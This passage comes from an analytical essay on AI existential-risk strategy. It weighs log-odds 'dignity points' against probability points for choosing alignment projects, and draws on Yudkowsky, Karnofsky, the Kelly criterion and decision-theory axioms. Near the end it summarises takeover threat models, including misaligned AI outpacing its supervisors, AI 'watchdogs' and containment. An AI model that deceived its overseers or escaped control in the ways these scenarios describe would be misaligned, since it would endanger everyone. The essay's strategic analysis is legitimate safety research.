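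The difference in risk is 25 points for men, for women and for the whole population. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that the average of the groups' risk differences, weighted by group size, always equals the difference for the whole population. The pessimist relies on this when she multiplies a project's gain in points in each world by her credence in that world.

They also prove that ratios of probabilities average correctly if each group is weighted by its share of the cases that would have occurred without the treatment. The pessimist would therefore weight each world by its share of her overall survival probability. The hard world contributes 0.09 of the 5.09 points, or 1.8%, and the intermediate world contributes the other 98.2%. Project B doubles the hard world's contribution, which increases her chance of survival by about 1.8% of its present value. Project A increases the intermediate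 world's contribution by a third, which increases her chance of survival by 33%.

In *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, Pearce (2026) points out that the odds ratio's averaging problem is trivial when the outcome is rare in every group, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal. For someone who thinks survival is unlikely in every possible world, averaged bits therefore work if a project adds the same number of bits in all of them, but they can mislead if it doesn't. Suppose this person gives equal credence to two worlds, where the probabilities of survival are 0.1% and 0.001%. A project that adds one bit only in the first world raises the overall probability of survival by about 0.05 percentage points, while one that adds a bit only in the second raises it by about 0.0005. Both projects average half a bit, although the first raises the chance of survival a hundred times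 as much.

### The sense in which hard worlds are worthless

Project B still has value to the pessimist if she measures in points, although people often say that this measure treats hard worlds as worthless. With eight billion people alive, B's 0.09 points are about seven million lives in expectation. In 2021, people in effective altruism suggested a price of $100 million to $1 billion for 0.01 points. At that price, she should be willing to pay between $0.9 billion and $9 billion for B. B is the better purchase if A is unavailable or costs more than about 19 times as much.

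The hard world has the most room for improvement, since it contains about 95% of her P(doom). Making survival certain there would add 89.9 percentage points, compared with only 5 in the intermediate world. But the chance of survival in the hard world starts so low that a modest gain in log odds raises it by only a small amount.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives a formula for how much this matters when nobody knows which world we are in. The essay is mainly about the chance that a surviving humanity achieves a very good future, but its model also covers survival. It starts with a campaigner who thinks a city council bill has a 50% chance of passing. She might think so because the members are undecided, in which case lobbying could well change the result. She might also think so because the members will follow the mayor, who has already made up his mind, and she doesn't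 know which way. In that case, lobbying will probably achieve little.

The model assumes that a unit of effort moves the log odds by the same small amount, α, whatever the true probability p. The gain in probability is then αp(1 − p), as in the rule for small steps. When p is uncertain, with average p̄, the expected gain is:

α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p]

If the campaigner knew the true probability was 50%, the variance would be zero and the bracket would be 0.25. If she thought it was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the variance would be 0.25 and the expected gain would be zero. For a given average, uncertainty about p always lowers the expected gain.

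For the pessimist, p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.0483, and subtracting the variance of 0.0224 leaves 0.0259. General alignment work that improves the log odds equally in both worlds is therefore worth about 54% as much as it would be if she knew that p was 5.09%. About 97% of that value comes from the intermediate world, although the hard world has 90% of her credence and accounts for 95% of her P(doom).

That low share depends on α being the same in both worlds, and Forethought warns that effort can move the log odds by very different amounts, even within one problem. A project designed for the hard world could have a much larger effect there.

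### What a hard-world project would have to offer

Project B would match A if it added about 4.3 bits in the hard world instead of one. The chance of survival there would rise from 0.1% to 1.95%, a gain of 1.67 points after allowing for her 90% credence in that world. Each bit roughly doubles the chance of survival, so it adds about twice as many points as the one before. The first four bits add 0.09, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.70 points. If every bit added only as much as the first, B would need about 19.

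Small projects can't benefit from this compounding. If A added only a hundredth of a bit in the intermediate world, B would need to add about 25 times as much, or roughly a quarter of a bit, in the hard world to match it.

Her credences can also change which project wins. If both projects add one bit, B wins on averaged bits whenever she gives the intermediate world less than 50% credence, but it wins on points only when she gives that world less than about 0.6%. Between those two credences, the project she funds depends on the measure she chooses.

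Being more than 99.4% sure of the hard world is a strong claim when people such as Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%. The 0.6% threshold assumes that the alternative offers a 50% chance of survival. If it offers only 10%, the threshold rises to 1.2%, and she would still have to be nearly certain that views like his are wrong. Both thresholds take her credences as given, though such figures may not be reliable.

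The result also depends heavily on how hard the hard world is. In each row below, project A still adds one bit in the intermediate world, which is worth 1.67 points at 10% credence:

| Survival probability in the hard world | Points from one bit of B, at 90% credence | Bits B needs to match A | Credence in the intermediate world below which one bit of B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 0.3 | 33% |
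| 1% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.0009 | 10.9 | 0.006% |

At 90% credence in the hard world, a bit of B wins on probability points as long as the chance of survival in that world is above about 1.9%. Many people would call a world with a 3% chance of survival hard, and she should still work on the hard world in that case. Averaged bits give B a score of 0.9 in every row, whatever the chance of survival.

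Large efforts can also reverse the ranking at 0.1%. Five bits would raise the overall chance of survival by 4.7 points if they all went into the intermediate world and by 2.7 if they all went into the hard world. With six bits, the gains would be 4.8 and 5.3 points, because survival in the intermediate world is already close to certain after five. A funder who chooses one bit at a time may never notice this. She would put six bits into the intermediate world before a first bit in the hard world looked better than a seventh in the intermediate one, although putting all six into the hard world would have raised survival more. But six bits is a huge amount, enough to raise survival in the hard world from 0.1% to 6%, and Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects that add a few bits each.

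This suggests that a pessimist should look for projects that could greatly improve the chance of survival in the hard world, even if they probably won't. Suppose a campaign might persuade governments to stop developing very capable AI until people know how to align it, and that this would raise the chance of survival in the hard world to 50%. If the campaign had no effect in the intermediate world, it would need a 3.7% chance of success to match A. Pessimists would have to estimate that chance carefully, since Yudkowsky warns that plans in this field usually work less well than they seem to, and this applies to campaigns too.

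Anthropic drew a similar distinction in 2023. It expected safety research to have "an outsized impact" in intermediate scenarios, but thought it was "unlikely to move the needle much" in pessimistic ones. In those, the company would try to show that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe and would warn the world's institutions so they could stop dangerous systems from being built. This reasoning fits a measure in probability points, though Anthropic gave no figures. MIRI went further. Its end-of-year update (2024) announced a shift from technical alignment research to public communication and policy.

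A technical project aimed at the hard world may get most of its value from its effects in other worlds. One bit in the hard world adds as many points as 0.05 bits in the intermediate world. If Project B also added a tenth of a bit in the intermediate world, that side effect would add 0.17 points, about twice as much as the project's intended effect in the hard world. Someone choosing between two hard-world research programmes should therefore pay close attention to how useful each would be if the problem turned out to be easier.

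All these comparisons assume that survival is equally valuable in both worlds. *Which World Gets Saved* argues that reducing existential risk is not always the same as maximising expected welfare, because it also matters which worlds survive. People who survived a hard world might be unusually careful and cooperative, and so might build a better future. But for one bit of B to beat one bit of A for this reason, survival in the hard world would have to be about 19 times as valuable as in the intermediate one, which would require the future after an intermediate world to be worth at most about a twentieth of what it could be.

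### Extra nines in very safe worlds

Log odds stretch the top of the probability scale as much as the bottom, so averaged bits also put a high value on making a safe world slightly safer. Suppose an optimist gives 90% credence to an easy world, where survival has a probability of 99.9%, and 10% to the same intermediate world. Her overall survival probability is 94.91%. Project A is still worth 1.67 points to her. A project that adds one bit in the easy world raises survival there from 99.9% to 99.95%, which is worth 0.045 points overall. Project A is therefore worth about 37 times as much as the easy-world project in points, and about 44 times as much in the log odds of her overall probability. In averaged bits, the easy-world project is worth 9 times as much as Project A.

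Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines, so that 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Adding a fourth nine to survival in the easy world takes 3.32 bits, and so does adding a fifth. Each is worth almost 3 averaged bits to the optimist, 30 times as much as Project A. The fourth nine adds 0.081 points and the fifth adds 0.0081. Even a guarantee of survival in the easy world would add only 0.09 points, while the possible gain in bits has no upper limit.

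A pessimist who averages bits to give full credit to work in hard worlds has to give the same credit to work in easy ones. If she gave 45% credence to a world with a 0.1% chance of survival and 45% to a world with a 99.9% chance, one bit of progress in either would score 0.45. She couldn't use the greater danger in the first world as a reason to value progress there more.

Howes observes that nearly all the change in probability happens between natural log odds of −5 and 5, or probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3%. Survival probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9% lie outside this range, so a small gain in log odds adds very few probability points at either.

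Measuring a project by the share of the remaining risk it removes can lead to a similar mistake. Cutting the risk of doom from 0.1% to 0.05% removes the same share as cutting it from 50% to 25%. Forethought shows that this measure works if one multiplies it by the remaining risk, which turns the share back into probability points. Bits need a similar correction, and for small gains the multiplier is p(1 − p) times the credence in that world.

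*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes the usual argument for giving little weight to easy worlds. If people can handle alignment by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, humanity probably survives anyway, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should generally focus on worlds where this process fails. The argument makes sense in probability points, because an easy world has little risk left to remove, but someone who averages bits has no reason to accept it. It also doesn't settle how to choose among the dangerous worlds. Nearly all the pessimist's P(doom) comes from the hard world, so she would fund Project B if she went wherever the most risk was.

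## The coherence objection and the case from repeated effort

Someone who maximised the average log odds of survival across possible worlds would also sometimes choose an option that leaves humanity less likely to survive, and would sometimes accept a loss to avoid learning something. A commenter on "Death with Dignity" called this goal incoherent because pursuing it would break the axioms of expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that log odds are a short-term guide for people who expect many more chances to improve the odds, and that the long-run aim is still to maximise the probability of survival.

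### The axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. Completeness means she can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both options carry the same chance of giving her C instead.

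In the plain version of the theorem given in *The Bayesian Mindset*, a person either maximises the expected value of whatever she cares about or makes decisions that are flawed in some way. Her decisions might be inconsistent or self-defeating, or they might just look odd, as when she picks A over B but switches to B once C is also on offer.

The theorem also assumes that a gamble is only a list of final outcomes and their probabilities. So if the prize in one lottery is a ticket for another, we can multiply the probabilities and treat the two as a single lottery, but someone who averages log odds does not do this.

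### Two lotteries

Suppose humanity can have either a sure 0.5% chance of survival or an even lottery between 0.1% and 1%. The lottery gives a higher overall chance, 0.55%. But the log odds of 0.1% and 1% are −9.96 and −6.63 bits, and their average, −8.30 bits, corresponds to a survival probability of only 0.32%. A person who maximises average log odds therefore chooses the sure 0.5% and gives up one-eleventh of the survival chance the lottery offers.

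The logarithm is concave, not convex as the commenter said when explaining the result. Its curve flattens as the number grows, so the average of two logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. Log odds are concave below 50% and convex above it, where the mistake goes in the opposite direction.

| Option | Overall survival probability | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery between 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | −8.30 bits |
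| Sure 0.5% | 0.5% | −7.64 bits |
| Even lottery between 90% and 99.9% | 94.95% | +6.57 bits |
| Sure 96% | 96% | +4.58 bits |

In the safer pair, the person who averages log odds takes the lottery, although the sure option gives humanity a better chance of survival. She would even prefer the lottery to a sure 98.9% chance of survival, accepting a 5% chance of doom instead of 1.1%. Averaging log odds makes her too cautious when survival is unlikely and too reckless when it is likely.

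Someone who uses the log odds of her overall survival probability makes neither mistake, because 0.55% is higher than 0.5% on any scale that increases with p. As in the earlier choice between a hard-world project and an intermediate-world one, the problem comes only from averaging.

A defender of averaging could say that it breaks no axiom if the outcomes are the probabilities themselves. A 1% chance of survival would then have value in itself, with a utility of −6.63, whether or not humanity survives. This is consistent and is roughly what *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* meant by changing one's goal. But a person with this goal prefers a 0.5% chance that humanity lives to a 0.55% chance, and few people who care about survival would accept that.

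### Why the order shouldn't matter

*On expected utility, part 2* argues step by step for treating a two-stage gamble as a single gamble. Suppose you prefer a coin flip that saves five lives on heads to saving one life for certain, and a flip that saves fifteen on heads to saving five for certain. You start with a ticket that saves one life and pay a dollar to swap it for the flip for five. The coin lands heads. Before you collect, you pay another dollar to swap the five lives for a flip for fifteen. You have now chosen a plan that saves fifteen lives if both coins land heads and nobody otherwise. If you were happy with each step, you should also have been happy with the whole plan at the start, despite its 75% chance of saving no one.

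A person who averages log odds can't reason this way, because the value she puts on a plan depends on when people learn humanity's chance. Suppose she has the even lottery between 0.1% and 1%, and nobody will announce which chance humanity got. She values it at 0.55%. If somebody then promises an announcement, she values it at 0.32% and swaps it for a sure 0.5%. If he cancels the announcement, she swaps the sure 0.5% for a similar lottery with an overall chance of 0.51%, and if he promises an announcement again, she swaps the new lottery for a sure 0.46%. Each round lowers humanity's chance, though only the timing of the news has changed.

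Breaking an axiom isn't always a sign of a mistake. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* discusses whether every capable mind must end up obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and suggests an economy as a possible exception. Someone who cares a lot about a particular event may spend his money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, he is poorer and has less influence, so adding a chance of the event changes the economy's preferences about what to do if it doesn't happen. That violates independence, though each person in the economy may be consistent.

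Alignment funding could work like this, since people who expect hard worlds spend their money on hard-world research and have less left if the world turns out to be easy. The field as a whole might then break the independence axiom without any of its funders making a mistake. But this defense does not apply to the person with the announced lottery, because she is one person with one goal and she ends up with less of what she wanted.

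### Paying not to know

The same commenter pointed out that someone who maximises expected log odds might avoid learning facts that bear on survival. Suppose she thinks the survival probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, depending on how hard alignment is, and an experiment would tell her which. Her overall probability is now 0.55%, which is −7.50 bits in log odds. After the experiment, her log odds will be either −9.96 or −6.63 bits, for an average of −8.30. She therefore expects the experiment to lower her log odds by 0.8 bits, even though learning the result makes nobody less safe.

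To prevent the experiment, she would accept any cut in humanity's chance that left it above 0.32%. She would even refuse an experiment that helped. Suppose that learning the bad news would let researchers change their plans and raise the 0.1% chance to 0.15%. The experiment would raise the overall chance of survival from 0.55% to 0.575%, but her average log odds afterwards would still be only −8.00 bits.

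When survival is likely, she has the opposite problem. If the two possibilities are 90% and 99.9%, finding out which is true raises her average log odds from 4.23 to 6.57 bits. Even if nobody could use this information, she would value it more than a project that quadrupled the odds of survival.

A person who maximises the probability of survival has no reason to avoid free information. Learning alone does not change her average probability of survival, and if what she learns improves her decisions, the average goes up.

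The person who uses log odds could remove the fear of information by averaging the log odds of the two worlds before the experiment as well, which gives −8.30 bits both times. But she would then have to decide what counts as a world. The 0.1% world includes futures in which a researcher has a crucial idea and futures in which he doesn't, and she could average over those separately. If she keeps dividing, she reaches futures in which humanity certainly survives or certainly doesn't. Their log odds are plus and minus infinity, which have no average.

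She has to stop dividing the possibilities somewhere, and the result depends on where she stops. The commenter raised a version of this problem by asking whether logical uncertainty (uncertainty that enough reasoning would settle) should count the same as uncertainty about quantum events. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because the result is the same however finely she divides the possibilities.

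### Betting part of a bankroll

Choosing a unit doesn't commit anyone to averaging it. Another reader illustrated this by saying that he measures his wealth in dollars but doesn't value every dollar equally. *The Bayesian Mindset* makes the related point that the theorems require people only to act as if they maximised expected value, not to write down probabilities or do the sums. A rule of thumb in bits is therefore acceptable if it leads people to the choices that maximise the probability of survival. In his reply, Yudkowsky tried to show when it would.

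He compared survival to a gambler's bankroll. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet repeatedly, each time with a 51% chance of doubling her stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, since each bet adds 2% to her expected wealth. After ten bets she has $1,219 on average, but only about a 1 in 840 chance of having any money left.

Gamblers and investors often use the Kelly criterion instead. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* gives the share of the bankroll to stake as w − (1 − w)/b, where w is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. This is 2% for the 51% bet and 50% for an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning. Many people would think the second stake wild, but *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020) describes the rule as conservative because it maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll rather than its expected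 size.

Over enough bets, the Kelly gambler is almost certain to end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction. But staking everything each time would give her a higher average wealth, because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. If every dollar were worth the same to her, however many she already had, she should stake everything. The Kelly rule makes sense for someone who would get little use out of such a fortune.

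Yudkowsky thought that working for log odds makes sense under similar conditions. People must expect more chances to gain log odds later, and must not expect chances to gain a lump sum of probability, which adds the same number of points whatever the baseline. They must also be able to continue the work until the gains start to shrink, as the gambler's do when she has more money than she can use. People should then chase dignity in the short term, he wrote, "at least until you're out of the curve's basement", and play for absolute probabilities in the long term. A reader found this the clearest account of why anyone would adopt the attitude and thought it belonged in the post.

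The comparison suggests taking small gains seriously, because they multiply one another. It also suggests not staking everything on one plan, but that advice applies in fewer cases than it seems to.

Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. A drastic plan has a 40% chance of quadrupling the odds and a 60% chance of making survival impossible. If no other work will improve the odds, the plan raises the chance of survival from 0.10% to 0.16%, so people should take it. If other work will add ten bits, the chance of survival is 50% without the plan and 32% with it (a 40% chance of reaching 80%), so they should refuse.

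The two choices are equally good when the other work adds eight bits, which would bring survival to 20% on its own. If the other work adds less, the drastic plan is the better choice, because the chance of survival is almost proportional to the odds at these low levels, just as utility is proportional to wealth for a gambler who values every dollar equally. A pessimist who expects humanity to stay far below 20% therefore can't use the Kelly rule as a reason for caution. She needs Yudkowsky's other reason, that drastic plans in this field are much less likely to work than people think.

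### Ten projects of one bit

The case for taking small gains seriously is stronger. If the odds of survival again start at 1 to 1,024 and ten projects each add one bit, survival becomes as likely as not. The first project raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 points, from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the last raises it by 16.7 points, from 33.3% to 50%. The average gain is 5 points per project.

If ten funders each judged a different project at the starting baseline, each would value their project at 0.1 points. Their valuations would total about 1 point, although the ten projects together add almost 50.

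This could stop all ten projects. Suppose each costs $5 billion, and each funder will pay up to $100 million for 0.01 points, the lower of the prices that people in effective altruism suggested in 2021. At the starting baseline, a project is worth a little under $1 billion, so nobody funds it. At the same price, the whole set would be worth about $500 billion and cost $50 billion. But the funders would have to complete enough of the projects. If they stopped after four, they would have spent $20 billion on gains worth $14 billion.

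The value of a project therefore depends on how much other work will happen:

| Bits from other projects | Survival without this project | Survival with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.39% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.78% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 11.1% | 5.2 |
| 9 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 12 | 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 |

If only one other project succeeds, the two together supply two bits and raise survival to about 0.4%, so neither adds much in probability points. If other people supply three bits, a project adds 0.8 points. That is eight times what it adds at the starting baseline, but less than half of what one bit in the intermediate world was worth to the pessimist of the previous section.

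If the other nine projects are certain to happen, leaving out any one of the ten lowers survival from 50% to 33.3%, regardless of their order, so whoever decides about that project should value it at 16.7 points. We can't add these values together, since ten of them make 167 points. Each person can use the 16.7 figure to decide whether to do her part, while the average of 5 points is a fairer way to share the credit.

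Some work, such as Yudkowsky's preparation for a lucky surprise, is valuable only because of what other people do later. One reader's example was electing a president who reasons well. This wouldn't solve alignment, but it would improve the chances of a letter like the one Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible.

### Whether a pessimist can expect more gains

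A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that anyone who expected to keep gaining log odds should already be more hopeful. The objection rests on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she is certain that ten one-bit projects will happen, her survival probability is already 50%. The 0.1% is the chance of survival if everyone stops work now.

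Suppose instead that she gives a 10% chance to nine other projects succeeding and a 90% chance to only one succeeding. Without her project, the probability of survival is 33.3% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, or 3.5% overall. Her project raises this to 5.35%, a gain of 1.8 points. That is about 19 times the gain she would expect starting from a 0.1% chance of survival, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which nine other projects succeed.

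The gain is large because her overall probability was never as low as 0.1%. One bit can at most double the chance of survival in each case she considers, so it can at most double her overall probability. If she puts the probability of survival at 0.1% after allowing for everything other people will do, a project that adds one bit in every case adds at most 0.1 percentage points. The other projects she expects can't raise that limit, because the 0.1% already accounts for them.

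The bankroll argument therefore corrects baselines that leave out future work, as the ten funders' did. It gives someone whose low estimate already includes that work no reason to value a project more. Yudkowsky's estimate seems to include it, since he wrote that a good forecaster would have allowed in advance for trouble she couldn't name. Such a forecaster should also allow for unexpected help.

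News also tends to lower a careful pessimist's log odds. If every probability she might end up with is below 50%, her log odds must fall on average as she learns more, because the log odds curve is concave in that range. In the experiment above, they fell by 0.8 bits. This agrees with Yudkowsky's expectation of more bad news, though her average probability stays the same. Any gain in log odds she can count on has to come from work she hasn't yet included in her estimate.

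The commenter suggested a reply to the objection for people who estimate survival from causes they can point to, such as existing research groups and known methods. They might not raise their estimates just because research fields usually make progress, since that is an abstract consideration with no specific mechanism. This method is reasonable for estimating the chance of survival without further work. But as forecasts, their estimates will be too low whenever useful work they couldn't name turns up, and they should expect to revise them upwards.

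### Survival as a repeated bet

Morse notes that the Kelly stake depends on the gambler's own estimate of her edge over the bookmaker. If she thinks she has a 75% chance of winning an even-money bet, she stakes half her bankroll. If the true chance is 55%, the bet is still in her favour, but staking half will typically shrink her bankroll by about 8.5% each time. She can see her losses and change her stake, but alignment funders could overrate their projects for years, because nobody can observe the odds of survival and researchers often disagree about whether a project raised them.

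The gambler also owns her bankroll, whereas everyone shares the odds of survival. One company or government can put everyone's odds at risk without asking the people who have been gradually improving them.

Some people apply the Kelly rule to AI development itself. They argue that building a technology that could end the world bets the whole bankroll, which the rule forbids unless winning is certain. Critics reply that AI research consists of many separate projects, so developers can start small and raise their stakes if the early results are good. Starting small works for systems whose failures people can survive, but it offers less protection if the danger begins with the first system that people can't control.

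Yudkowsky's condition about lump sums may not hold either. Suppose an independent way to survive, such as a treaty that stops dangerous projects, has a 1% chance of working. At odds of 1 to 1,024, it adds one percentage point, or about 3.5 bits, so it looks far better than a one-bit research project on either measure. But if other work will add nine more bits, the treaty adds only 0.7 points to the final chance of survival, since humanity might have survived anyway, while the research project adds 16.7. The research project adds more than the treaty if other work will add four bits or more. Someone who takes the largest gain in log odds available today would choose the treaty regardless of how much other work is coming.

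The comparison with search algorithms relies on fewer assumptions about the world. The commenter who raised the coherence objection compared log odds to WalkSAT, a program for problems in which many constraints must all hold at once, such as fitting all of a school's classes into one timetable. The program changes one thing at a time, usually to reduce the number of broken constraints. A timetable with two clashes is as unusable as one with fifty, but it is probably closer to one with none. Counting clashes therefore helps to find a solution, but nobody would choose two clashes for certain over a good chance of none. The program can also get stuck when a few clashes remain and no single change removes them, so it sometimes makes a random change that may add clashes. People who accept only projects that visibly add to the log odds could get stuck in the same way.

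The biggest difference from gambling is that survival is decided only once. A gambler who stops after three bets keeps whatever she has won, but if dangerous AI arrives after three projects, humanity either survives or it doesn't, and the bits gained matter only for how much they raised the probability of survival. The card game in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is a closer match in this respect, since a player can only win or lose, and a player who is behind on the last turn should make whichever play is most likely to win. Whoever chooses the last project before dangerous AI arrives can't count on anyone to build on it, so she should choose the one that adds the most probability points.

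## Whether pessimists should plan for easier worlds

A pessimist who chooses projects by the probability points they add will spend much of her effort on worlds easier than the one she expects. A bit of progress adds the most points where survival is about as likely as not, and she thinks the actual world is probably much harder. For the pessimist who gave an intermediate world only 10% credence, that world still accounted for about 97% of the value of general alignment work. By this measure, she should work mainly on projects that would help if her pessimism is mistaken.

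People can easily take this reasoning too far. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and knows of strong arguments that it can't work. The reader thinks that if those arguments are right, everybody dies whatever he does, so he may as well act as if they are wrong.

### Assuming a convenient world

Yudkowsky's main objection is that he expects the worlds where humanity survives to be ones where people kept working on the problem as they saw it, rather than assuming an easier one. In those worlds, people improve their poor chances until something unexpected makes the problem easier and they are in a position to use it. He thinks pleasant surprises do happen, but seldom the particular one that someone's plan needs.

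Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is easier than she expects, split equally among twenty possible surprises. She could build a project around one of them that would add 40 points to the survival probability if that surprise turned out to be true. Since each surprise has a 0.5% chance, the project adds 0.2 points in expectation. General work that adds only 5 points, but does so under any of the twenty surprises, adds 0.5. The specialised project would have to raise survival from 0% to 100% to match it. But if one surprise accounted for half of the 10%, a project built around it would add 2 points, four times as much as the general work. The objection therefore applies to people who overestimate the probability of the one surprise they have in mind.

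He also observes that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Someone might assume that today's alignment methods will work on much more capable systems, that a clear warning will come in time, that the leading companies will stop racing, and that governments will act sensibly. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8%. A plan that adds 50 points only when all four hold is worth 0.4 points. Someone who remembers only the first assumption would value it at 15 points, about 37 times its actual value.

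Assumptions like these may not be independent, since a clear warning would make companies and governments more likely to act. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the other three has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6.5%. A planner who writes down her assumptions can make this kind of estimate, but Yudkowsky thinks most people don't count them. He also says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

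His other objection is that desperate schemes usually do harm. The people who invent them have learned to dismiss counterarguments by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, which removes a check on bad plans. The schemes also take money and people away from work on the actual problem. Yudkowsky says that even a scheme that seemed certain to work, including to him, might have a 50% chance in practice.

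Anyone who thinks that humanity is "dead anyway" will also assume that damage doesn't matter. That would be correct if survival were impossible unless the scheme's assumption held. Suppose instead that the assumption has a 1% chance of being true, and that the scheme adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival if it holds but lowers that chance from 5% to 4% if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.2 points, and the expected loss is almost 1 point. When a commenter argued that people should break ethical rules for a gain as small as one in 100,000, another replied that most people's judgements about such gains are wrong, often even about whether the action helps or hurts.

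### Weighting worlds by credence

These objections apply to someone who treats an unlikely assumption as true, but not to someone who weights worlds by credence. She adds up the weighted results from every world, including those where her project fails or does damage.

Suppose she is comparing general alignment work with a gamble that helps only in the intermediate world. The gamble might be a plan to deploy powerful AI early with today's safety methods and use it to stop more reckless projects.

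| World | Credence | Survival now | With the gamble | With general work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Fairly hard | 30% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| Intermediate | 10% | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| Overall | | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.8% |

Someone who simply assumes the intermediate world compares 70% with 55% and takes the gamble. But weighting the worlds by their probability shows that the gamble slightly lowers humanity's chance of survival, while general work raises it by 1.2 points. If evidence moved eight of the ten points of credence in the intermediate world to the hard one, the gamble would lower that chance by 1.8 points instead of 0.1. Someone who had already assumed the intermediate world would have no reason to change plans in response.

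Yudkowsky's objections therefore show that people shouldn't assume a convenient world, but not that they shouldn't weight worlds by credence. He seems to accept this, since he presents the objections as following from expected utility once people make sensible corrections to their numbers. The imagined reader left out how unlikely his assumptions were to all be true and how much harm his scheme could do elsewhere, and a careful calculation would include both.

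A careful calculation can still go wrong if hope affects the credences. A person who wants to work on a particular project can raise her credence in the world where it helps from 2% to 10% without noticing, and nobody can easily show that she is mistaken. Yudkowsky's advice to stay mentally in the world one thinks is real is partly a defence against this.

### Playing to outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish encourages people to look for ways of winning without fooling themselves about the odds. "Outs" are the few ways a losing card player could still win. He warns readers not to bet on some particular unlikely scheme. The real world is much more complex than a card game, he writes, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He suggests searching for alignment strategies that might work, finding extremely talented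 researchers, and looking for policies that would gain time or make AI companies race less.

He distinguishes convenient assumptions from things that must go right for humanity to survive. He thinks any successful plan will probably need several such things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one even if the others are unlikely to happen in time.

In probability points, worlds without some condition X add nothing to any project's value if nobody survives in them and no available project could change that. So leaving them out doesn't change which project is best. But if people sometimes survive without X, leaving those worlds out can hide both the damage a project does there and the good other projects would do.

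It is hard to know whether X is really necessary. One commenter gave the example of buying more time, which some people would see as an out. Many bad plans for buying time could have terrible side effects, yet they would look rational to someone who thought there was no other way to save the future. A person implicitly makes that assumption if she doesn't ask whether somebody else might find a way she has missed.

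Another commenter pointed out that in a complicated game, one of a player's outs may be that the next few turns won't be as bad as she fears. If so, ordinary good play will usually beat a strategy built around drawing one card. For alignment pessimists, that out is the possibility that the problem is easier than they think, and they can take advantage of it by doing sound general work. A third worried that a hundred people playing to their own outs without shared leadership would often work against one another.

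Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky here. He thought that people who say "if there's a chance, it has to be X" have very often doomed themselves from the start. He wrote that it is often better to prepare for good surprises in a less specific way, and that adding log odds seemed the right way for a pessimist to do this. He also agreed that people should often just try to earn the next dignity point rather than assume that humanity will somehow collect enough of them, even though the points would matter only if it did.

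### Karnofsky's case for luck

How far a pessimist should plan for easier worlds depends on how likely those worlds are. In his 2023 post *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky thought they were quite likely and argued that luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover.

His story has two stages. First, someone has to build safe AI systems of roughly human ability. Karnofsky thought this might turn out to be easy or extremely hard. Companies then trained models mostly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning. He saw some hope in this because it gave the models many human concepts and few opportunities to earn rewards by deceiving people. Some simple precautions, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, might also work without any breakthrough.

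Then people have to stop anyone from deploying a dangerous system. By this stage, safe AI systems might greatly outnumber unsafe ones and do much of this work. They might find an alignment method that works at any scale, or produce evidence of danger so clear that governments start to monitor AI development. They might also make computers secure enough to contain very capable systems.

Karnofsky then considers the main arguments that this is hopeless. AI might become far more powerful than its supervisors before they have safe human-level systems to help them. It might be very hard to reach human-level ability without the system acquiring ambitious goals of its own. Or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even when safe ones greatly outnumber them. He gave each of these less than a 50% chance. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance that all three were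 wrong would be 12.5%, close to his estimate of more than 10%. He doesn't do this calculation, and survival wouldn't be certain even if all three were wrong, but it shows that his optimism is limited. His story also needs several things to go right, so Yudkowsky's point about multiplying probabilities applies to it.

Karnofsky expects society to handle AI badly, with flawed safety measures and rules that companies can get around. But he thinks society could still avoid catastrophe, just as someone sleeping under a bed net with holes may not catch malaria. He rejects the view that only a miracle can help and that people should therefore only buy time and support brilliant researchers. He thinks good security, communication and relations with regulators can also improve the odds. He suspects some people hold the miracle view because they would rather do intellectual work than deal with public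 relations.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

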